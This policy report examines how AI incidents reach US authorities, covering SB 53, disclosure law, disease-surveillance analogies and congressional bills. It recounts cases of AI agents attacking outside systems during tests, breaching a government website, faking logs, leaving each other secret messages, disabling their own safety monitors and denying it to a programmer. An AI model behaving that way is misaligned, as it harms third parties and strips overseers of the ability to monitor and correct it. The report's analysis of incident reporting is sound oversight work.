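| Microsoft: Storm-2139 | US and foreign law enforcement | Preparing referrals in February 2025 |
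| Anthropic: copying of Claude | "Relevant authorities" | No exact date |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: cryptographic weaknesses | US government | "Promptly"; no exact date |

### What a company can legally hand over

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids email providers and similar services from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications, including to the government, unless an exception applies. It also restricts them from volunteering other customer records, such as names and internet addresses, to the government.

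Congress wrote the act long before chatbots existed, and how far it covers them is unclear. Anthropic could argue that it is the recipient of what users type into Claude, because they are writing to its own system, and the act allows a recipient to consent to disclosure. A court might instead decide that a chatbot is a service that stores and processes data for its customers, which the act can also protect. If a company wrongly assumes the act doesn't apply, the user could sue, so a careful company will often behave as if it does.

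The emergency exception lets a company give the government a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury, and that the danger requires disclosure without delay. If a user asked how to release anthrax at a stadium next weekend, the developer could send the conversation to the FBI immediately. The exception would be harder to use for someone who had spent months asking general questions about growing bacteria, because the company might not be able to say there was an emergency, even if the user might be dangerous. Disclosure is also optional when the exception applies.

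The emergency exception would have fit the espionage campaign poorly, since stealing data does not usually put anyone's life at risk. Another exception lets a company disclose what is necessary to protect its rights or property. Anthropic might have relied on that one, because the hackers had deceived it and abused its service. It could also have described the campaign to officials in general terms without sharing anyone's messages or account records.

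The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives clearer permission to share technical details, because it applies despite other laws, including the Stored Communications Act. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. If Congress lets the law lapse, a developer's lawyers would need more time to decide what a warning about hackers could include.

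None of this was much of an obstacle to reporting the cryptographic weaknesses, because the companies' own researchers had found them and could explain the mathematics without revealing anything about a customer.

#### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Congress does require companies that provide online communication or data services to the public to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. The center, a private nonprofit, makes the reports available to law enforcement. The Stored Communications Act specifically permits these reports, so a company does not have to decide whether there is an emergency. Large companies that knowingly and willfully fail to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first violation and $1 million for later ones.

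AI companies already use this system. OpenAI said it sent the center about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024. These figures exist because the law defines what a company must report and where to report it. There are no comparable figures for hacking or biological threats.

The law does not require companies to search for the material. If it did, a court might treat them as agents of the government, whose searches generally need a warrant, and the evidence could become unusable at trial. A law on AI misuse would raise a similar problem if it required developers to scan every conversation for signs of terrorism. Requiring them to report only threats they had already found would be legally safer, but a company could then avoid having to report by looking less carefully.

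Companies send very large numbers of reports to the child protection system. Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford found in 2024 that police struggled to identify the most urgent ones, partly because many lacked important details. AI developers would probably send far fewer reports about espionage or weapons, but a vague definition of what they must report and heavy fines could still encourage them to report almost anything.

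### The cases that stay private

Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows that a developer can warn the government about foreign hackers without a special law. The circumstances were favorable because the company and the government both wanted to stop the hackers, and Anthropic could present itself as the company that had caught them. Congress praised the company for coming forward.

A company has less to gain from reporting a case that makes its safeguards look weak, involves a valuable customer or concerns its own model acting without instructions. A dispute with the government could also discourage reporting. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Anthropic kept sharing information with other parts of the government, but a smaller company in that position might say as little as possible.

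Developers also have no common rule for when to tell federal authorities about misuse. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the industry had no formal process for reporting incidents. The White House's testing framework did not provide one, and officials did not let companies copy or photograph the framework, so some of the people expected to follow it relied on memory.

The published cases cannot show how often companies have stayed silent about incidents, because companies that do so usually don't publish reports on them either. In one case that became public, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada in June 2025 after its systems flagged the account for violent content. Staff considered alerting the police but decided against it because they saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone in the conversations. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler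 Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the shooting, and the public learned from press reports about its earlier decision not to do so. The company's standard for calling the police had been close to the emergency exception in American law. OpenAI may have applied that standard correctly and still missed a dangerous person. It later said it had broadened its criteria for referring users to the police, but outsiders still do not know how many similar cases it had decided not to report.

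## Would the AI incidents of 2026 have reached a federal agency?

The FBI learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from the victim, before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible. That year, an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare website, Anthropic's Claude models carried out four intrusions, and OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases. No known public account shows that anyone told the FBI, CISA, CAISI or Cal OES about these incidents at the time, but the companies may have done so privately, and reports to Cal OES are confidential. None of the incidents clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident, although one of the monitoring cases came close.

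### The attack on Hugging Face

The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and made it public on July 16. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

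The FBI received an early but incomplete report. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was, so investigators would naturally have looked for a criminal or a foreign government. Only OpenAI could tell them that the attack had come from its own test.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The article does not name the authorities or give a date, so OpenAI might have contacted them as soon as it discovered its role or just before its announcement.

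On July 31 the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) relies on OpenAI's public posts and news articles for its account of the attack. This suggests that these lawmakers had learned little through official channels, though it does not show what CISA or the FBI knew.

It is also unclear when OpenAI "discovered" the problem, which is when California's reporting period begins. Mission Local reported that the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. OpenAI later let outside researchers study only the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well it had investigated the incident. The company has since said in its technical report on the attack that it plans to make its incident response more centralized.

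### The Medicare website

On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

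OpenAI's email went to an address for the public to report security flaws, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late notice (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). His complaint was reasonable because OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government's own nine-day delay is more relevant to the United States. Services Australia had an inbox and a team that checked it daily, and news of the country's first incident of this kind still moved slowly. A US federal agency with no procedure for AI incidents could easily be slower.

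It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also told Cal OES or a US federal agency. The FBI or the State Department might well have wanted to know that an American company's software had broken into an ally's government website.

### Four intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on July 23. By the next day, Anthropic had found three intrusions. In each, a Claude model taking a test of its hacking skills had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access to it.

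One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. On July 27 Anthropic notified the partner that had built the tests and began contacting the three organizations. It had still not reached one of them when it published its account on July 30.

In August Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic wrote in September that it had notified all the affected parties.

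The July account does not mention telling any government agency, though Anthropic may have done so. In October, the company told White House officials about the visa applications and some other incidents, but it is unclear whether those included the four intrusions.

Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything wrong, so neither could have called the FBI as Hugging Face did. Nobody could have reported these intrusions until Anthropic checked its records. A strict reporting deadline would not have helped, because deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, and in the January case discovery took about seven months.

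Anthropic also changed its explanation of the intrusions. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developer intends. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and been too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. If SB 53 had applied, a report on the first three intrusions would have been due by August 8 and would probably have contained the milder July explanation. Anthropic could then have chosen whether to send Cal OES a correction.

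### The weakened monitoring at OpenAI

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Two AI agents were doing coding work inside OpenAI. On October 3, one turned off security alerts while repairing a testing system, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Three days later, the other removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told a human programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

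OpenAI did not consider the two incidents among its most severe, according to *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade oversight.

The incidents had no outside victim who could have called the FBI. The White House demanded immediate disclosure on October 9, after the incidents but before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI may have told federal officials before it told the public. No known public source shows whether it did, or when its staff first noticed what the agents had done.

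### How SB 53's definition filters these incidents

Three of SB 53's four categories require actual harm. No known account of these incidents reports a death, an injury, or property damage close to $1 billion. These three categories therefore exclude all of the incidents, including the breach of a foreign government's website.

The remaining category covers deceiving the developer. The Medicare breach almost certainly doesn't fit that one either, because nothing made public suggests that the agent tried to deceive OpenAI.

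The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared it with each part of the definition, which they say is identical in California, New York and Illinois. They concluded that arguably none of the three states required the attack to be reported.

#### The exclusion for tests

KQED probably read SB 53 too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only deception that occurs during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI does not appear to have planned for an attack on a real company. The same argument applies to Anthropic's tests, which were also meant to measure hacking.

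The exclusion also does not apply to the three categories that require harm. If one of these tests had led to a loss of control that killed someone, the developer would have had to report it.

#### What counts as deception

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique for defeating a developer's monitoring.

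Those findings came out in late August, after Cal OES told lawmakers on August 10 that the attack did not meet the threshold. It is not publicly known whether Cal OES reconsidered. The episode shows why an early decision that an incident need not be reported can be unreliable, especially when the developer still holds most of the evidence.

The Claude intrusions are a weaker case. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, but it found that one model's written reasoning was misleading enough that some of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the incident. It also had weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state. SB 53 does not specify whether that would count as deceiving the developer.

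#### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, even a clear case of deception is reportable only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest part of the definition for the Hugging Face attack to satisfy, because the attack caused limited financial harm and fell far short of mass injury or damage. But hundreds of agents jointly attacked a company without instructions, which arguably makes a much worse attack easier to imagine. SB 53 does not say how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material", so a company can reasonably adopt the narrower view.

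The October 6 monitoring incident comes closest to meeting the whole definition. The agent was doing ordinary work rather than taking a test, it removed a safeguard, and it made a false statement to a person at the company. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the agent did not use deception to remove the monitor, because the false statement came afterward. A regulator could answer that the denial helped keep the monitor off.

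The risk depends largely on why the agent behaved this way. If it carelessly copied some code and then gave a wrong answer about it, the risk of a catastrophe may hardly have changed. A tendency to escape monitoring would be far more worrying. OpenAI did not have a satisfying explanation when it disclosed the incident on October 20. If the company had discovered the incident on the day it happened, any report to Cal OES would have been due one day later.

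Arnold and Llerena object to this feature of the law. They argue that a company should not have to judge the risk before it reports an incident, because the reports should provide the information needed to make that judgment. They would require companies to report surprising behavior and serious security failures, with a short notice first and details later. This would produce more false alarms, but a short notice is little work for a large company.

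OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by August it had asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face attack, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

The table compares the four episodes. "None known" means that no notice has become public, and a private one remains possible.

| Episode | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | Notice to US authorities | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
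|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July 11–13 | About a week after the attack | After Hugging Face had found the attack itself | Hugging Face told the FBI; OpenAI told unnamed authorities | No, according to Cal OES |
| Medicare breach, June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | None known | Almost certainly not |
| Four Claude intrusions, the earliest in January | July 24 for three; August for the fourth | From July 27 | None known at the time | Probably not |
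| Weakened monitoring, October 3 and 6 | By October 20; exact dates not public | No outside victim | None known | Uncertain for October 6; less likely for October 3 |

### An invented case: stolen weights and no injuries

None of these incidents involved a foreign government stealing a model, which is one of the events federal agencies would most want to hear about. The following example is invented and assumes the law as of early December 2026.

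At 2 a.m. on a Monday, a security engineer at a large California developer notices that someone has copied the weights of the company's best unreleased model to a server abroad. Nobody has been hurt, and the company does not yet know that the thief works for a foreign intelligence service.

#### The first day

By 5 a.m. the engineer has told the company's executives and lawyers. They have no general legal duty to tell anyone else. SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident, and a theft of weights counts as one only once it causes death or injury. The rule probably does not apply yet, even if the executives fear the thief will use the model to help build a weapon.

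The report could therefore stop inside the company on the first morning. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI after a hacker broke into its systems in 2023. Executives told employees about the breach but not the FBI, partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, which relays a New York Times report. They may have been right, but a company usually has much less evidence about who attacked it than the FBI and the NSA do, and those agencies cannot compare the attack with others until they hear about it.

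At 9 a.m. the company may call the FBI, CISA, the NSA or its contacts at CAISI. One call could be enough, because the 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents requires agencies to alert each other. The FBI could start tracing the copied files that day while CISA helped secure the company's network. The warning could still stall if the official who took the call did not understand why the weights mattered.

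The White House's October demand for immediate disclosure would presumably also cover a theft of model weights, but no known law would require the company to comply.

#### The first two weeks

By Thursday morning, 72 hours after the discovery, the company might have to send the Pentagon a report, but only if it was a defense contractor and the theft had also affected its defense work. CISA's rule under CIRCIA would probably require a report by the same deadline, but it has not yet taken effect. New York's law would not require a report even once it was in force, because it uses California's definition.

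If the company were publicly traded, it might also have to disclose the theft to investors. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Privately owned developers do not have this duty.

European officials might learn of the theft within five days, because the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen model weights, to the EU's AI Office in that time. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows officials to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. With such an agreement in place, the US government could learn from the EU that a foreign government had stolen a California company's model weights.

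The 15th day passes without a report to Cal OES because none is due. The company could report voluntarily through the state's online portal, but its lawyers might advise against it. The California statute exempts reports of a "critical safety incident" from the public records law, and it is unclear whether a voluntary report about a lesser event would qualify. Trade secret rules might still protect the details. The clause that expressly allows Cal OES to forward reports to the federal government also uses the term "critical safety incident", so it might not cover this report.

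#### The following months

The company might also leave the theft out of its periodic risk summaries to Cal OES, because these cover only risks from its internal use of models. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so it could be unlawful for the company to claim that its weights were safe, but it could still say nothing about them.

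An employee might then tell the FBI, and SB 53's whistleblower protections could apply. The federal government could first learn of the theft this way, months after it happened.

Suppose that six months later the foreign service uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft has become a critical safety incident, which the developer must report. But the developer first has to find out that its model was involved. The foreign service will try to hide that, and American intelligence agencies may keep any evidence secret, so the developer might never learn that it has to report the incident.

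Arnold and Llerena want states to require reports of model theft even when nobody has been harmed. With that change, a developer would have to report a theft to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES could then choose whether to pass the report to the FBI.

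## How do disease reports travel from states to the federal government?

Doctors and laboratories in the United States must report certain diseases to a state or local health department, which then notifies the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). No general federal law requires the department to notify the CDC, but every state takes part. California and New York could pass AI incident reports to the federal government in a similar way, using agreed definitions, deadlines and a federal office that can be reached at any time. But the disease system handles millions of fairly similar cases, and it struggled with COVID-19 and the 2022 mpox outbreak because both were unfamiliar.

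### From the clinic to the CDC

Suppose a child with a rash sees a doctor, and a laboratory finds measles. State law requires the doctor and the laboratory to tell the health department, whose staff find out whom the child may have infected and offer those people vaccines or treatment. The CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* calls this step "case reporting". In the next step, "case notification", the health department sends the CDC a record of the case without the child's name. CDC measles specialists then look for outbreaks and changes in how the disease is spreading.

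Reporting cases to the states is mandatory, but states notify the CDC voluntarily. Congress has authorized the CDC to publish national disease figures but has not required states to supply the data. Sixty health departments do so, according to a Federal Register (2026) notice: those of the 50 states, New York City, Washington, D.C., five US territories and three Pacific island nations with close ties to the United States. Together they send nearly 3 million case reports a year, according to *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, from the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), the association of officials who track disease for the states.

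The health departments send about 90 percent of notifications as automated, encrypted messages from databases they already use. The CDC estimates that a state spends 20 minutes a week on these messages and another 75 hours checking the figures at the end of the year.

In return, the CDC gives states money, guidance and extra help during outbreaks, and alerts them to threats elsewhere. If people in Idaho fall ill from contaminated lettuce, health officials in Oregon will want to know before the same lettuce reaches their shops. This shared interest helps explain why the voluntary system has lasted.

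Before sending a record, a health department removes most of the details that identify the patient, including the name and street address. The CDC may still receive the date of birth, the date of diagnosis and the county. According to the Federal Register notice, someone could identify the patient by combining these with other information. Each record also carries a coded case number, which states use to link it to their own investigation, according to CSTE (2026). The CDC can therefore ask a state about a case without learning who the patient is.

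### Agreeing on what to count

Each state decides which diseases doctors must report, so the lists differ. Some states do not require reports of valley fever, a fungal infection, and so send the CDC no cases, according to the CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*.

The national list comes from CSTE, which works closely with the CDC. According to CSTE's *Position Statements*, a member drafts a proposal to add a disease, experts and a committee review it, and the other members comment. Representatives of state and territorial health agencies then vote at the annual meeting. Since the states choose the list themselves, they have less reason to resent it as a federal demand.

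An ordinary proposal must arrive 13 weeks before the meeting. In an emergency, CSTE's board and one of its committees can approve an interim statement at any time of year, and the members vote on it later. CDC told health departments that CSTE used this procedure to add COVID-19 to the list on April 5, 2020. The addition came about 11 weeks after the first confirmed case in the United States.

CSTE also writes the case definitions, which are uniform criteria for counting a disease, so that a case in Texas is counted the same way as a case in Maine. Doctors do not use them to decide how to treat a patient.

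Many case definitions allow for uncertainty. Washington State Department of Health's *Anthrax* (2022) sets out three levels of certainty for a disease that can kill within days. A case is "suspect" if the symptoms fit and someone has ordered an anthrax test. It is "probable" if there is also a preliminary laboratory result or a link to a likely source, such as a contaminated animal hide. It is "confirmed" only after a definitive test.

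The CDC (2026) protocol specifies how certain health departments must be about a case before they notify the CDC. They wait for confirmation of measles, but report botulism, a poisoning that can cause paralysis, before anyone has classified the case. The protocol also sorts diseases into three levels of urgency.

| Urgency | What the health department does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely urgent | Calls the CDC's Emergency Operations Center within 4 hours and sends an electronic record by the next business day | Smallpox; botulism from food; anthrax from an unknown source or a possible attack |
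| Urgent | Calls the same center within 24 hours and sends a record in the next scheduled transmission | Measles; mpox; naturally occurring anthrax that responds to treatment |
| Routine | Sends a record in the next reporting cycle | Salmonella; Lyme disease; tuberculosis |

The 4 or 24 hours begin when a case meets the criteria for notification. Anthrax appears in two rows because its urgency depends on how the person was infected. A case in a farmer who caught it from a sick cow is much less worrying than a case in an office worker who has never been near cattle.

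### The Florida anthrax case of 2001

On October 2, 2001, a hospital in Palm Beach County, Florida, admitted a 63-year-old photo editor with a fever and confusion. A quick test of his spinal fluid showed rod-shaped bacteria that looked like anthrax. County and state health officials heard about it the same day. The state laboratory and the CDC confirmed anthrax on October 4, and CDC staff reached the county later that day (CDC 2001).

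*First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) reports that the editor died three days after entering the hospital. He had not been near any likely natural source of anthrax, but samples that investigators took on October 5 from his computer keyboard and his mailbox at work contained the bacteria. His colleagues remembered him holding a letter containing white powder close to his face.

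On October 3, officials had asked people at his workplace to report any flu-like illness. The next day a doctor reported a second patient, the company's 73-year-old mail distributor, who had been hospitalized in another county since October 1. He survived. Investigators eventually offered antibiotics to 1,114 people who had spent time in the building.

The editor died, but the first report led investigators to the source and to other people in danger. A single hospital could hardly have found either, because it would have seen only one of the two patients.

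Today the four-hour deadline might begin earlier. Under Washington State's guidelines, a test like the editor's counts as preliminary evidence if the bacteria have the right shape and arrangement. He would then be a probable case, and his health department would call the CDC on the first day, without waiting for confirmation. Anthrax experts are available at all hours through the Emergency Operations Center, according to CDC's *Laboratory Information for Anthrax Testing*.

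The FBI can also join a disease investigation early. The Washington State Department of Health tells local officials to treat every anthrax case as possible bioterrorism until they can rule it out, and warns that FBI agents may want to attend interviews even when nobody suspects an attack. Health officials and the FBI can therefore start working together before they know whether a crime has taken place.

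### COVID-19, mpox and missing data

The system did much worse when the CDC quickly needed detailed information about an unfamiliar disease. CDC researchers studied 1.3 million confirmed COVID-19 cases that health departments had individually reported by May 30, 2020. Only 45 percent of the records included the patient's race and ethnicity, and only 22 percent included information on other health conditions, which made it harder to tell who was in most danger.

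Reports also arrived late. In the summer of 2020, computer problems in California left as many as 300,000 disease records waiting to be processed, though not all of them concerned COVID-19. Counties were using case numbers at the time to decide whether businesses and schools could open. California could not promptly send the CDC cases that it had not finished processing.

In 2022, health departments already knew how to notify the CDC of a case of mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, but the CDC had no settled way to collect the extra details it wanted. *Deployment of the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (Rainey, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials used four different case forms. The CDC then had to match up the answers and remove duplicate records. In July 2022, the CDC asked health departments to send incomplete data as soon as they had it and fill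 in the gaps later (CDC, 2022).

The CDC also wanted to know who was getting the mpox vaccine, but it could not make states report this. It needed a data use agreement with each jurisdiction, setting out what data the jurisdiction would share and how the CDC could use it. By August 4, two and a half months after the first American case of the outbreak, 51 jurisdictions had signed, and officials were still negotiating with the rest while distributing scarce vaccine.

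The federal government had some influence over states because it controlled the mpox vaccine. Federal officials considered each jurisdiction's vaccination data when deciding how many doses to send, according to the National Association of Counties' *Biden administration takes steps to address monkeypox outbreak*. CDC's *Mpox Funding* also lists reporting those data among the activities required of funded states.

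The federal government had used money even more directly to get COVID-19 data from hospitals. In August 2020, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programs for older and poorer Americans, required hospitals to report daily as a condition of participating in the programs. A hospital that kept refusing could lose its federal payments, and few hospitals could survive without them. The requirement ended in April 2024, and the agency introduced a weekly version that November.

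In March 2020, Congress passed a law requiring laboratories to report the result of every COVID-19 test until the public health emergency ended, which it did in May 2023. Both requirements applied directly to the organizations that had the information, so they avoided the constitutional limit on federal orders to state officials.

*Notifiable Disease Reporting*, a policy statement from NACCHO, the national association of local health officials, recommends that the routine system add a fast and secure way to exchange unexpected kinds of data. Officials would then have it ready before the next emergency.

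### What could an AI reporting system borrow?

No known proposal copies the notifiable disease system for frontier AI incidents, so the following suggestions are inferences from how that system works.

#### Common definitions

California and New York already share a definition of a critical safety incident, but it has no category for suspected or probable incidents. A duty to report suspected incidents might have let Cal OES warn a federal agency about the OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor, before the company could explain why the agent did it.

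The two states could also use something like CSTE to keep their definitions up to date. Their officials could meet every year with technical experts from CAISI and agree on changes. CSTE can revise a disease definition at its annual meeting, whereas California has to pass a law to change the definition in SB 53.

#### Urgency tiers

An agreed protocol could set the forwarding deadlines that both state laws lack. It might ask state officials to call a federal agency within four hours if a model was still out of its developer's control or someone was using it to make a weapon. It could allow 24 hours for stolen weights, if the states began requiring reports of thefts that had not yet hurt anyone, and longer for incidents already under control.

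Quick forwarding would help only if the company also reported quickly. If a developer took all 15 days that SB 53 allows, it would hardly matter whether Cal OES called federal officials in four hours or 24. The disease system avoids this problem for anthrax because the laboratory, the local health department and the state are all supposed to act immediately.

#### A federal desk

A state health official with a suspected smallpox case calls one number at the CDC, whereas an official at Cal OES with a worrying AI report would have to choose among the FBI, CISA, CAISI and the White House, and might reasonably call all four. A single desk would remove that choice. It could bring in other agencies for problems it lacked the power to solve itself, just as health officials bring in the FBI when they suspect bioterrorism.

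But the desk would need staff who could understand the report. The CDC's phone number is useful because an anthrax expert is available when someone calls. If an AI desk had only a general duty officer at night, a four-hour deadline might just move the delay from Sacramento to an inbox in Washington.

#### Standing agreements

The mpox outbreak is a good argument for signing data agreements in advance. Agreements should be easier to reach for AI incidents, because only a few states have frontier AI laws, whereas the CDC had to negotiate with dozens of jurisdictions over mpox.

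States would also be more willing to share if they got something in return. Cal OES has little experience with deceptive AI models, so it might welcome an offer from CAISI to analyze them. Federal agencies could warn Cal OES when they had seen a similar problem elsewhere, as far as secrecy allowed.

Federal money would give the government less leverage over AI developers than it did over hospitals. Agencies could require incident reporting in their contracts with developers, but a developer with many private customers could give up those contracts if it disliked the terms, while most hospitals cannot give up Medicare.

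### How far does the comparison hold?

Some AI researchers have borrowed from public health, though mainly to interpret incident data rather than to move reports between governments. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, call epidemiology a "useful comparison". AI systems, like germs, reach populations of unknown size, and many of the harms go unreported. They argue that standard case definitions carry over to AI, as does the practice of separating how many people are exposed to a danger from how often it hurts them.

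In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the comparison with public health to self-driving cars. They took 75 incidents, spread over more than ten years, from a public database that relies on news reports, and sorted the history of those incidents into phases like those of an epidemic, such as rare or rapidly expanding. They then compared the results with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars.

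Abraham and colleagues found that the two barely matched, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who read the same news-based data did better and spotted changes that the statistical methods had missed.

Frontier incidents would be even harder to analyze statistically. So few developers and events fall under the state laws that some years may have one report or none. A federal office could learn little from counting the reports and would do better to have experts read each one closely.

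Rarity is a weak objection to having an emergency channel. Washington State last recorded a human case of anthrax in 1957, but it still tells laboratories, doctors and county officials exactly whom to call. Rare events may need written procedures more than common ones do, because nobody remembers what happened last time. Frontier AI incidents are better compared to anthrax than to salmonella.

The variety of AI incidents is a more serious problem. In the Florida investigation, Traeger and colleagues found that all the bacteria they compared, from the first patient, his workplace and a post office, were genetically indistinguishable. Doctors knew which antibiotics to use. By contrast, there is no standard test for whether a model has deceived its developer, and a fix for one company's model might not work on another's. The disease system handled unfamiliar problems worst, and a federal AI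 desk would face them almost every time.

Removing names would also protect AI companies less well than it protects patients. An unnamed patient in a disease record may be any of thousands of county residents, but "a large California AI developer" could describe only a few companies, and the technical details of the incident might identify which one. Federal investigators would often need to know the company's identity anyway, because only that company could give them access to the model.

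A doctor has little to lose by reporting a patient's anthrax, but a frontier developer is reporting its own failure, so it has good reason to decide that an event falls just outside the definition. Doctors who fail to report cases are usually busy or have missed the diagnosis.

Adverse event reporting in medicine, where companies must report harm connected with the drugs and devices they make, is a closer parallel to AI incident reporting than disease reporting is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a similar system for AI. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) uses nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as models instead of disease surveillance.

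Another criticism is that reports of harm come too late. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) contrasts databases of past AI failures with its own method of looking for warning signs across many of a system's outputs before they lead to harm. The same criticism applies to most of SB 53's definition of an incident, and forwarding reports faster would not change that.

The disease system also relies on states because people get sick everywhere, and the CDC could not easily replace the more than 3,000 state, tribal, local and territorial agencies that CSTE counts as reporting data. This reason hardly applies to AI, because there are few frontier developers and they could report directly to a federal office. For now, California's main contribution is the law that requires developers to report. If Congress created a federal duty to report, as it did for laboratories in 2020, there would be much less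 need for states to forward reports.

The experience behind disease reporting will be harder to copy than its rules. Congress first authorized the federal government to collect disease reports in 1878, and it took until 1928 for every state to take part. The CDC took over the national system in 1961, and state and federal epidemiologists have since had decades to learn which reports to worry about and whom to call. CAISI and its predecessor have existed for about three years, Cal OES has been receiving AI incident reports for less than one, and New York's office will not start until January.

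## What has Congress proposed for federal incident reporting?

Congress has not created a federal channel for frontier AI incident reports, although its members have proposed several since 2024. Most of the recent proposals would send the reports to the Commerce Department. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including some that hurt nobody. Any bill not enacted by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027 will expire.

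### The first bills

The earliest proposals relied on voluntary reports. In May 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure A.I. Act, which would have directed NIST and CISA to adapt the existing catalogs of software flaws to AI and to set up a public database of AI incidents, including near-misses. In September 2024 Representative Deborah Ross introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have directed NIST to add AI flaws to its National Vulnerability Database and to work with companies on a way to collect incident reports. The House Science Committee approved Ross's bill, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended.

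In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much tougher bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to hand over information before deploying a system. The penalty for refusing would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025).

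Hawley said that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). But the bill would not set a deadline for reporting an incident after a system's release. The department could ask a developer about a failure, but only after learning of it some other way.

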